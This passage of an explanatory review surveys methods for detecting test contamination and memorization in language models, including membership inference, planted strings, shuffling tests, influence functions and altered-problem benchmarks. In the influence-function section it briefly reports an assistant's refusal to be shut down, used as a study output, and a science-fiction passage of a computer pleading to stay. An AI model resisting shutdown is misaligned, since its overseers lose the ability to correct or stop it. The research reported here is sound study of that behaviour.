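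They then replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles, first with articles that shared few seven-word sequences with the training data, and then with articles written from August 2023 onwards. The table gives the AUC for the largest model.

| Test | Unseen articles from the same source and period | Unseen articles with little overlap | Unseen articles from August 2023 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
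| Reference model | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Min-K% | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The model and the tests were the same in every column, so the higher scores came from the choice of unseen articles. On average, about a third or more of the seven-word runs in the original unseen articles also appeared in the Pile, compared with 14% of those in the later articles.

The same problem affects a well-known claim about GPT-3. Shi and colleagues chose the Min-K% threshold that best separated 50 books ChatGPT was known to have memorized from 50 books first published in 2023. They then applied it to excerpts from 100 other copyrighted books, and for nearly 90 books it flagged more than half the excerpts. GPT-3 may well have been trained on those books, but a threshold chosen this way would also tend to flag older books that were not in the model's training data.

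A "blind" baseline, which guesses from the text alone without using the model, can check for this problem. In one comparison in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), the blind baseline had an AUC of 0.79 on GitHub code, almost as high as the loss test's 0.81. But at a stricter threshold, the loss test identified 37% of the training texts and the baseline identified none, so the model's behaviour added some information.

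Duan and colleagues suggest that the tests do so badly on fairly matched texts because developers usually train on a huge corpus about once, which leaves little trace of each text, and because unseen texts share many phrases with the corpus. The tests did better on models that had trained on the same data several times, and slightly better on larger models.

Small edits can also hide a training text. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones, then used thresholds that flagged 10% of unmodified texts the model had never seen. The loss and reference tests flagged only 2% to 8% of the edited texts, a smaller share than of the unseen ones. Such tests will therefore often miss semantic duplicates of test questions. More natural rewording reduces detection less, but detection is weak even on the original text. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language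 Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.62 on original 32-token passages and 0.58 on paraphrased ones, across five open models.

### Stronger tests and their ceiling

The weak results could mean that the tests were crude, or that the models retained little to detect. The best way to find out is to train many reference models, some with a text and some without. The likelihood ratio attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, does this. It measures the text's loss in both groups of models, then determines whether the tested model's loss fits better with the first group's losses or the second's.

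Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran this attack on a scale that no outsider could match against a commercial model. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and typically used 128 for each attack. They trained each model once on the amount of text that a standard rule recommends for its size. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was only 0.553.

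Repetition made detection easier. Training a model with 44 million parameters twice on half the data raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. A larger model trained for ten passes through the data reached an AUC of 0.80. Longer texts and texts used late in training were also easier to detect.

Even the attack's top predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest for one model, 713 were in its training data and 287 weren't. Half of the candidate texts were training texts, so a top score multiplied the odds of membership by about 2.5. If a text had a 10% chance of being in the corpus before the test, a top score would raise that to only about 22%.

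The researchers also tested whether the model could recite the texts that the attack had correctly identified. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each text and measured the probability of the next 50. For the easiest text, the model had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of reciting the continuation, so someone would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing it once. A model's predictions can therefore show that it trained on a text it is practically unable to recite. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a successful test shows that the model memorized something about a text but doesn't identify what it memorized.

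### Why a high score does not prove membership

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better tests wouldn't solve the problem. To accuse a developer of using a text, an author has to show that the model would be unlikely to behave this way if it hadn't seen the text. This requires the test's false positive rate, which is the probability of flagging the text when the model trained without it:

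FPR = P(test flags *x* | model trained on the same data without *x*)

The direct way to measure this rate is to retrain the model without the text, perhaps many times, which outsiders can't do.

Researchers often estimate a test's false positive rate by measuring how many other unseen texts it flags. Zhang and colleagues show how this can go wrong even when the texts don't differ in date or style. Suppose half of all models trained without a particular text would predict it very well, while every such model would predict all other unseen texts poorly. Running the test on the other texts would give a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for this text is 50%.

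Comparing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces the difference in dates, but the cutoff may not separate texts the model was trained on from texts it wasn't. If the developer collected a website years before the official cutoff, the tester would be looking for articles that were never in the data. OpenAI has also acknowledged that some of its training data came from after the stated cutoff.

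Comparing a published book with its unpublished drafts doesn't reliably show whether a model trained on the book, even though the author can be sure that the model never saw the drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list and could have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from the corpus, the published book would still be more predictable to the model than the Leo Osborne version, because the model trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. For the same reason, a model that can summarise a book may have trained only on texts about it.

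Whether the training data included a particular document or only the same material from another source matters more in a copyright case than in a dispute about memorization. A court may need to know whether the developer copied the book itself. Someone who suspects that a model recalled the answer to a test question should be just as concerned if the training data included the answer in a forum discussion of the test. A membership test could wrongly conclude that the test file was in the corpus but still be right that the model was trained on the relevant material.

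But the test might also react to much less specific material. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks often flag unseen examples that closely resemble training examples. They conclude that such attacks can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorized, but not which ones it trained on. If a test flags the baker's problem, the model may have seen only other problems with the same template.

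### Planted strings

Testers can calculate the false positive rate if they choose part of the text at random before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper hides a random nine-digit number in the code of each article's web page. After a model comes out, the newspaper compares how well the model predicts an article's real number and 99 other random numbers. If the model never saw the real number, each of the 100 is equally likely to rank first, so the real one will do so only 1% of the time.

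If there are |*X*| possible strings and the tester decides beforehand to count any rank up to *k* as a detection, the false positive rate is at most *k*/|*X*|. For the top 1,000 of a billion possible numbers, that is at most one in a million. The tester doesn't need to retrain the model to get this bound, because the probability comes from the tester's random choice of string.

The string must be random and must not influence anything else in the corpus, so Zhang and colleagues recommend meaningless text that people are unlikely to read or quote. A publisher can also spread the random signal through the wording by using a secret key to favour some words over others. They report that researchers can detect such watermarks with high confidence even if only 5% of the training text contains them.

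People who create new benchmarks can plant strings in them, but it is too late to add strings to copies of older tests already on the web. Model developers may also remove hidden text when they clean web pages, so failing to find the string doesn't show that the page was absent from the training data.

### The shuffling test

Many benchmarks list their questions in random order. Suppose a file contains word problems about a baker, a florist, a grocer and a tailor, in that order. A model that trained on the file may have learned that the florist comes after the baker, and it would then assign the published order a higher probability than most of the other 23 possible orders. Without that training, a model should be no more likely to favor the published order than any other.

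Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions *m* times and computes it again for each shuffle. The *p*-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model never saw the file, is

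*p* = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (*m* + 1)

If the published order is more probable than all of 99 shuffles, *p* = 1/100 = 0.01. That is the lowest value 99 shuffles can give, so strong evidence takes a lot of computation. The researchers therefore developed a second version of the test, which divides the file into sections and shuffles the questions within each. It then tests whether, across the sections, the published order is consistently more probable than the average shuffle. This can give much smaller *p*-values with fewer shuffles, but its error rate is only approximate.

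To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens, including ten test sets they had planted, most with around 1,000 questions. The method reliably detected sets that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

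*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of language models in many languages, got a different result with the same kind of test. It found evidence of several multilingual benchmarks, including the reading test XQUAD, in the training data of instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters, at a significance level of 0.001.

Such results depend on the assumption that the published order is arbitrary. If a reading test groups its questions by passage, any competent model will assign that order a higher probability than a random one, because each question helps it predict the next one about the same passage. Testers can avoid this by shuffling whole groups of questions.

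The test also requires access to the model's token probabilities. It can miss contamination if the developer trained on the questions one at a time in random order, or if the questions came from separate web pages. And because it treats the file as a whole, it doesn't show which answers the model has memorized.

### Reciting long passages

When nothing has been planted in a text, the strongest evidence that a model was trained on it is that the model can reproduce a long passage word for word. Zhang and colleagues explain why with a rough bound. If a tester tries |*P*| prompts and there are |*U*| about equally plausible outputs, the chance that a model would produce the target without having seen it is at most about |*P*|/|*U*|. For a 50-token passage with two equally plausible choices for each token, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages, so the chance of a lucky match after 1,000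 prompts is about one in a trillion.

A model's output is evidence that a passage was in its training data only if the output would be hard to guess otherwise. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence, and neither is repeating a string from the prompt. Gan and colleagues describe a definition that rules out such repetition, under which a passage counts as memorized only if a prompt much shorter than the passage can elicit it. Zhang and colleagues mention a *New York Times* article about Russian bounties in Afghanistan, which ChatGPT continued with the newspaper's exact words even though the sentence could have ended in many other ways.

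Most short test questions don't provide evidence this strong. Suppose someone gives a model the start of the baker's problem, and it continues with "twice as many in the afternoon" and a price of 3 dollars. If one in five plausible continuations uses that phrase and one in 20 uses that price, a model that had not been trained on the problem would match both about once in 100 attempts. A match on one question is suggestive, and matches on many questions from the same test are more convincing.

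A model's recitation of a passage is better evidence that the words were somewhere in the training data than that a particular document was. A developer could delete a novel from the corpus but keep reviews and fan sites that quote it, and the model might then recite the quoted passages. It might even assemble a longer passage from overlapping quotations.

A model may have memorized a text even if it fails to recite it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that what testers can extract depends on the prompt and on how the model selects tokens, so extraction underestimates what the weights contain. Developers may also filter outputs to stop a model from reciting text it has stored.

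### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Detection is probably hardest for questions that a developer used in reinforcement learning. Singh notes that post-training can obscure the signs of membership in the training data, and that researchers have started to build detectors for contamination at this stage.

One likely reason is that this training reinforces the model's own successful solutions instead of teaching it to predict a published text. If the baker's problem were in this data, the model might become very likely to write "42 × 3 = 126", but training wouldn't directly make the wording of the question or the published solution easier to predict. The order of the questions in the test file wouldn't leave a trace either, since developers usually mix problems into batches.

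Indirect tests are poorly suited to finding leaks in reinforcement learning data. This is a serious gap, because leaks this late in training have little time to fade. Spiesberger's team could find the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data because it was public. With a closed model, outsiders would have had to rely on indirect tests.

### What positive and negative results allow us to conclude

A well-designed shuffling test, a planted string or a long recitation can show that a model was trained on a text, but not that the model relied on that text to answer a question.

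A positive result from a loss test or Min-K% is much weaker evidence, but it can help researchers choose what to investigate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of researchers who generate huge numbers of passages from a model and use membership inference to pick out the few worth checking by hand. False alarms do little harm there because somebody verifies each selected passage.

Negative results have caused more confusion. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Min-K% to support the claim that its test questions were largely absent from the models' training data. The paper states the rule backwards, treating a high average log-probability as evidence that a text was not in the data. The conclusion would be weak even if the rule were stated correctly. Suppose a test correctly flags 20% of training texts and wrongly flags 5% of unseen ones. If there was a 50%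 chance that a question was in the corpus, a negative result lowers it only to about 46%.

A negative result from a shuffling test is more informative if the researchers have shown that the test detects a leak of the suspected size in a similar model. Even then, the test can detect only copies in the published order. Angulo and colleagues argue that outsiders who probe a closed model can't verify that test questions were absent from its training data, and that an honest report would often list contamination as "unknown".

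## Tracing answers back to training documents

Researchers could test whether an answer depended on a document by retraining the model without it, but retraining a large model is too expensive, so they use less direct methods. Some check whether a model does better on questions about material that appears often in its training data. Others estimate mathematically how an answer would change if one document had been given more weight in training. Both methods require access to the training data, so the evidence comes from open models and from developers who study their own models.

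### Accuracy and frequency

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, an open 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then gave the model simple arithmetic problems with a few solved examples in the prompt. The model's accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between multiplication problems that started with 24 and those that started with 23.

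To summarise such differences, they subtracted the model's accuracy on the rarest tenth of the terms from its accuracy on the most common tenth. The table shows this gap for prompts with eight examples. For arithmetic, the terms are the first numbers in the problems, and for conversions they are numbers paired with a unit of time.

| Task | Average accuracy | Gap between common and rare terms |
|---|---|---|
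| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 points |
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 points |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0 points |

Razeghi and her co-authors argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with common and rare numbers. GPT-J clearly didn't have a dependable method. But the researchers don't claim that frequency causes the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. Difficulty could also contribute, because small and round numbers are both common in text and easier to multiply. A model also gets more practice with common numbers, which would help it learn a method as well as memorize answers. There is no gap when GPT-J converts decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, but it gets nearly all of those conversions right, so a gap couldn't show up there.

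Memorized products are still a plausible explanation of the multiplication results. The test had only 5,000 problems, and the gap grew to 86 points when Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the first number appeared near the correct answer.

### Counting related phrases

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, counted pairs of phrases instead of single numbers. They took a phrase *q* from a question and a phrase *a* with a related meaning from its answer, then estimated from the corpus how likely *a* is to accompany *q*:

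P(*a* | *q*) = (times *q* and *a* occur in the same document) / (times *q* occurs)

They compared these estimates with the probabilities a language model gives to the same answer phrases. They call the rank correlation between the two "distributional memorization". It is 1 if the model and the corpus rank the phrases in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

For the Pythia models, the correlation was above 0.35 on TriviaQA's trivia questions when measured with three-word phrases, and it rose with model size. It was weaker on MMLU's exam questions, where it fell as models grew. It was not statistically significant on translation or on GSM8K's word problems. Larger models also translated with more phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile.

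The contrast between trivia and translation is informative, although 0.35 is a modest correlation. Translation quality was higher for languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile, yet the models' output didn't follow the frequencies of those pairs. The models seem to have learned to translate a language from seeing more text in it, without copying its most common pairings. The GSM8K result is much weaker evidence about how capable models reason, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems.

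*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares a Pythia model's predictions after strings from the Pile with counts of every token that followed those exact strings in the corpus. The predictions matched the counts almost perfectly for 20% of a sample chosen to include many repeated strings, and differed greatly for some of the others. The test favoured counting as an explanation, since every string came from the training data. Izzo adds that counting can't explain how models continue patterns in partly random text that the corpus never contained.

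### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if training had given one document slightly more weight. In the usual formula, the influence of document *x* is

influence(*x*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ)

Here θ is the trained model's weights, and *f* is the output of interest, usually the log-probability of an answer. *L*(*x*, θ) is the model's loss on the document. ∇*f* and ∇*L* are their gradients, as in Domingos's formula. The Hessian, *H*, describes how the loss on the whole corpus curves as the weights change. Its inverse shrinks the document's effect in directions where changing the weights would quickly make other predictions worse. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights to reduce the loss.

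Suppose a model's only weight, *w*, is its estimate of the price of a loaf, and it trains on ten receipts. Nine give the price as 3 dollars, and one gives it as 4 by mistake. If the loss on a receipt is (*w* − price)²/2, training settles on the average, 3.10, and *H* is 1. The model then predicts that 42 loaves will sell for 130.20 dollars. The influence of the mistaken receipt on that prediction is −42 × (3.10 − 4), or 37.80. The training loss is an average over ten receipts, so removing this one should lower the prediction by a tenth of its influence, 3.78, to 126.42. Retraining without it gives 126. The estimate is slightly off because it extrapolates linearly from the effect of a tiny change in how much the receipt counts.

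A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found that influence was spread over many training passages, which suggests that typical outputs don't come from memorizing a few.

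The most influential passages also changed with model size. For one output, an assistant's refusal to be shut down, the top passages for a model with 810 million parameters shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. But even in large models, a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order, so what the models learned still depended heavily on how the text presented it.

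### What factual answers and worked solutions depend on

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare recall with reasoning. Two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved simple equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The researchers chose kinds of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time.

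The researchers then ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each answer, including any written steps. They searched the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%, for the answer itself. For the slope questions, they also checked the top 100 for documents that showed how to calculate a slope.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
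| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with the method in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The documents that showed the method included a JavaScript function for the equation of a line and a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. Discussions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common among the most influential documents for mathematical questions as in the whole sample.

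The same documents also tended to matter for different problems of the same kind. A document that strongly influenced one slope calculation usually had a strong influence on others with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation, as one would expect if each depends on the few documents that state the fact. The correlation also mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. Some of the correlation between mathematical problems did come from the way the models formatted their steps.

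Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical solutions than on factual answers, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. But for the larger model, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on mathematical solutions than on factual answers. Ruis and colleagues suggest that this could be noise, or that a model needs to see a fact many times to memorize it.

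### Whether the answers were there to find

The absence of answers from the top 500 means little if they weren't in the sample. If the full corpus had a trillion tokens, a sample of 2.5 billion would be 0.25% of it, so a document that occurred once would have a 1 in 400 chance of being included. A solution with 100 scattered copies would appear in the sample at least once only about 22% of the time. The models could therefore have relied on rare documents that nobody ranked.

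The researchers searched part of the sample for answers to individual steps. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found such answers in documents that weren't among the 500 most influential. The models had probably seen "7 − 4 = 3" many times, but the documents containing such steps weren't especially influential. For slopes and equations, the researchers found answers to only three steps, so the evidence that the models learned a method for slopes comes mainly from the documents that did rank highly and how they influenced the models across problems.

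### How far to trust influence scores

Ruis and colleagues checked their scores by finetuning another 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading comprehension examples. After they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and trained again, accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after they removed 2,000 at random. This is good evidence that the scores identify useful training examples, but the check covered a short finetuning run, not pretraining. The main study also ignored the data used for finetuning and considered only some of the models' layers.

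Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame approximation errors and training that stops before the weights settle, but their main objection is that a change in a model's weights needn't produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. Repetition in a corpus also makes attribution harder, because removing one of many similar documents may not affect the model's output. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant documents and distractors make attribution less accurate.

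In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested a related tracing method that follows the actual steps of training. They trained small models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, and compared the effects the method predicted with the results of retraining. Over 100 training steps, the predictions for a 152-million-parameter model were accurate, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Over a full run of a smaller model, the correlations were only about 0.2. Rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with a different random start or different training settings, but patterns for whole types of text did. This is a reason to put more trust in the finding that documents showing a method matter than in the exact rank of any one document.

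The same study removed whole types of text and continued training. The test had 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, while the training text contained chained calculations only in the opposite order. The table shows how many problems the model solved after each removal.

| Text removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The same amount of text, chosen at random | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
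| Single sums, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |

Removing worked examples stopped the model from learning the task, whereas removing single sums did much less damage. This supports the idea that demonstrations of a procedure matter more than stored results. But the worked examples used the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers. With nothing removed, the main model eventually solved all 200 problems. It can't have recalled complete chains, because none of the test's chains were in its training text.

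### Matching a model's words to its corpus

Influence calculations still take too much computation to run over trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), built for the Allen Institute's open models, instead finds long, distinctive runs of words in a model's answer that also occur in its training data, and displays the documents that contain them. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

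In one example, the model solved a combinatorics problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. The step is standard textbook material. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the output.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on answers to moral questions and found little overlap with the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in its decisions. But decisions are short, so they had few tokens to match.

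Like other searches for matching words, OLMoTrace misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables, and it often failed to rank the true source of longer snippets first.

### Retrieving an answer and retrieving a method

Ruis and colleagues call the models' approach to mathematics "unlike retrieval", meaning the models don't seem to fetch stored solutions. They don't claim that the models reason independently of their training data, and they accept that a model can recall a solution it has seen often enough. Someone who shares Kambhampati's view that models reason by approximate retrieval could reply that the models retrieve procedures.

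Suppose a model is asked for the slope of the line through (2, 3) and (6, 11). A document that gives the formula (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁) doesn't contain the answer. The model still has to substitute the four coordinates, subtract twice and divide 8 by 4 to get 2. Retrieval can explain where the formula came from, but not how the model applied it. A model asked for the height of Mount Everest, by contrast, can answer by retrieving the number alone.

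The claim that models retrieve may well be true if "retrieval" includes recalling a method and applying it to new numbers, but then it doesn't imply that models will fail when the numbers change. Influence scores can't show how a model carries out the steps, and the model might still recall that 11 − 3 is 8 while working out the rest.

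## Performance on altered versions of familiar problems

Researchers need the training data to trace an answer to documents, but anyone can rewrite a problem and check whether a model still solves it. These tests change a detail that a stored answer would depend on, keep the skill the problem requires, and compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. If both versions are equally hard, the drop in accuracy estimates the share of problems that the model solved only because they were familiar. The remaining accuracy is the share it can solve without that help.

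### Four changes to one word problem

In the original problem, a baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, at 3 dollars each, and takes in 126 dollars. The table shows four ways to change it.

| What changes | New version | Right answer | Revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | A tailor sells scarves instead | 126 | none |
| Numbers | 16 loaves in the morning, 5 dollars each | 240 | 126 |
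| An irrelevant clause | Five of the loaves have seeds on top | 126 | 111 |
| The rule | Every number is in base 9 | 140 | 126 |

New names catch only a model that depends on the exact wording, and new numbers don't catch one that has learned the template.

Failure on the version with the irrelevant clause is evidence of a shallow shortcut. A model that has learned to use every number in a word problem might subtract the five seeded loaves, multiply 37 by 3 and answer 111. The clause doesn't test for a stored answer, because a model that recalled 126 would be right.

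Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. In base 9, 14 + 14 is still 28, but 14 + 28 is 43, because 4 and 8 make twelve, which is one nine and three ones. This is the column method that children learn, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. A model with a general method for arithmetic should be able to make that change, while memorized base-10 sums would mislead it.

### Addition in unfamiliar bases

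In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks, each with a familiar version and at least one "counterfactual" version that follows a less common rule but needs the same reasoning. They tested GPT-4 and three other models from the same period. They checked that the models understood each new rule by asking a much easier question about it, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20).

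The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, on sums of two-digit numbers when the prompt asked it to work step by step.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-number check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Sums, no examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Sums, 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 usually understood the rule but often failed to apply it. The results were similar on other tasks. GPT-4 was right 88% of the time about whether a chess opening was legal, but only 54% of the time when the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions. Guessing would score 50%.

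Wu and colleagues concede that some altered versions may be harder. For example, sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. A musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. But difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern in the table. Base 16 needs six extra symbols, yet GPT-4, given no examples, did better in base 16 than in base 11. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both are much more common in text than bases 9 and 11.

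The effect of the worked examples is harder to explain as recall. GPT-4 scored about 60 points lower in base 9 than in base 10 without them, but only 12 points lower with 16 examples. The examples can't have supplied the answers, because there are 5,184 pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9. Much of the original drop therefore came from GPT-4 failing to use a method it could follow once shown.

GPT-4's accuracy on four-digit sums was 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues see the slower decline with length in base 10 as a sign of memorization, but it could also come from adding column by column with occasional errors, since accuracy falls faster with length when errors are more common. If GPT-4 got each column right 62% of the time in base 9, it would get about 38% of two-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums right, close to its actual scores.

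### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and with a shift of 2 it becomes ECV. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) recommends this task for separating memorization from reasoning, because more complex tasks can hide the causes of success. The task also largely avoids the objection that altered versions are harder, since shifting by 2 is no harder than shifting by 3.

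In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They tested 100 sentences with each of the 25 possible shifts, and each prompt named the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13, but only 2% with a shift of 2 and fewer than 3% with any other shift. In a large sample of web text, 1, 3 and 13 were the most common shifts. Julius Caesar used 3, and people on message boards use 13 to hide text such as spoilers.

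GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent. For example, it decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Even with the familiar shift of 13, its accuracy fell from 51% when the answer was an ordinary sentence to 13% when the answer was an improbable string of words.

This is among the best evidence that a model's success depended on familiarity, though a score of 2% doesn't mean that GPT-4 had almost no ability with that shift. A sentence counts as correct only if every letter is right, so a model that decodes each letter correctly 90% of the time would get a 50-letter sentence right 0.5% of the time.

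The gap soon narrowed. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did about equally well on ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answers were ordinary sentences, but better with 13 when they were improbable ones. It also sorted words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse order, and a gap appeared only when the researchers made the task harder by using words that all began with "i". The model used far more tokens on the rarer cipher, the shift of 12, even where its accuracy was the same.

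Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) report in *Strategy-Induct* that o3-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, decoded 615 of 625 words correctly (98.4%) across all 25 shifts. A model that could handle only the three common shifts would have scored at most 12%. These were single seven-letter words, which are easier than sentences, but any remaining effect of familiarity on this task must be small. With another prompt, the same model scored 25%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong format. A low score on an altered task can therefore have causes unrelated to the alteration.

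### Planning with the words replaced

Kambhampati's group called its disguised Blocks World problems Mystery Blocksworld. Picking up a block, for example, might be renamed "attack". GPT-4 solved about 30% of the ordinary problems but fewer than 5% of the disguised ones. In 2024, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones.

Those problems had at most five blocks. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new and much harder tasks in eight domains, including Blocks World tasks with up to 477 blocks. They made a disguised copy of every task by replacing each name with a random string. A separate program checked the models' plans. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

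| Model | Ordinary names | Random names | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234 tasks whether or not the names were disguised, because it doesn't use their meanings. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it on the disguised tasks. Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks with disguised names than with the original ones, a drop small enough that chance could account for much of it.

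Disguising a problem may not work if the model still recognizes it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocks World. Corrêa and colleagues note that earlier exposure may have helped it there. But the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by a net seven in those four domains and by the same number in the other four, where it had originally solved more. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain why the disguise affected its performance so little.

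*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also reports that Gemini 3 Pro still performed well on disguised Blocks World problems. Researchers still use such tests, though some disguises are incomplete. The prompt in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) replaces names with symbols such as "pred7" and "act3" but includes the comment "Blocks planning domain".

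### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced in 2024, applies the first three changes to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The researchers turned 100 problems into templates, made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Accuracy generally fell, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

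Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute this. With only 100 original questions, a model that gets 85% right has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a small drop may be due to the choice of questions. All the models faced the same questions, so drops in many models aren't independent evidence. If the numbers in the original questions were slightly easier, every model would do worse on the new versions.

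They retested 20 of the models using a statistical model of this form:

log odds(correct) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × variant + *β*₂ × *γ* + *u*

Here "variant" is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original one, and *u* accounts for some templates being harder than others. The term *γ* measures the size of the numbers as the sum of their base-10 logarithms. It is 1.62 for the baker's 14 loaves and 3 dollars, and 2.78 for 86 loaves at 7 dollars. If *β*₁ is clearly negative, the model does worse on altered questions even after adjusting for larger numbers.

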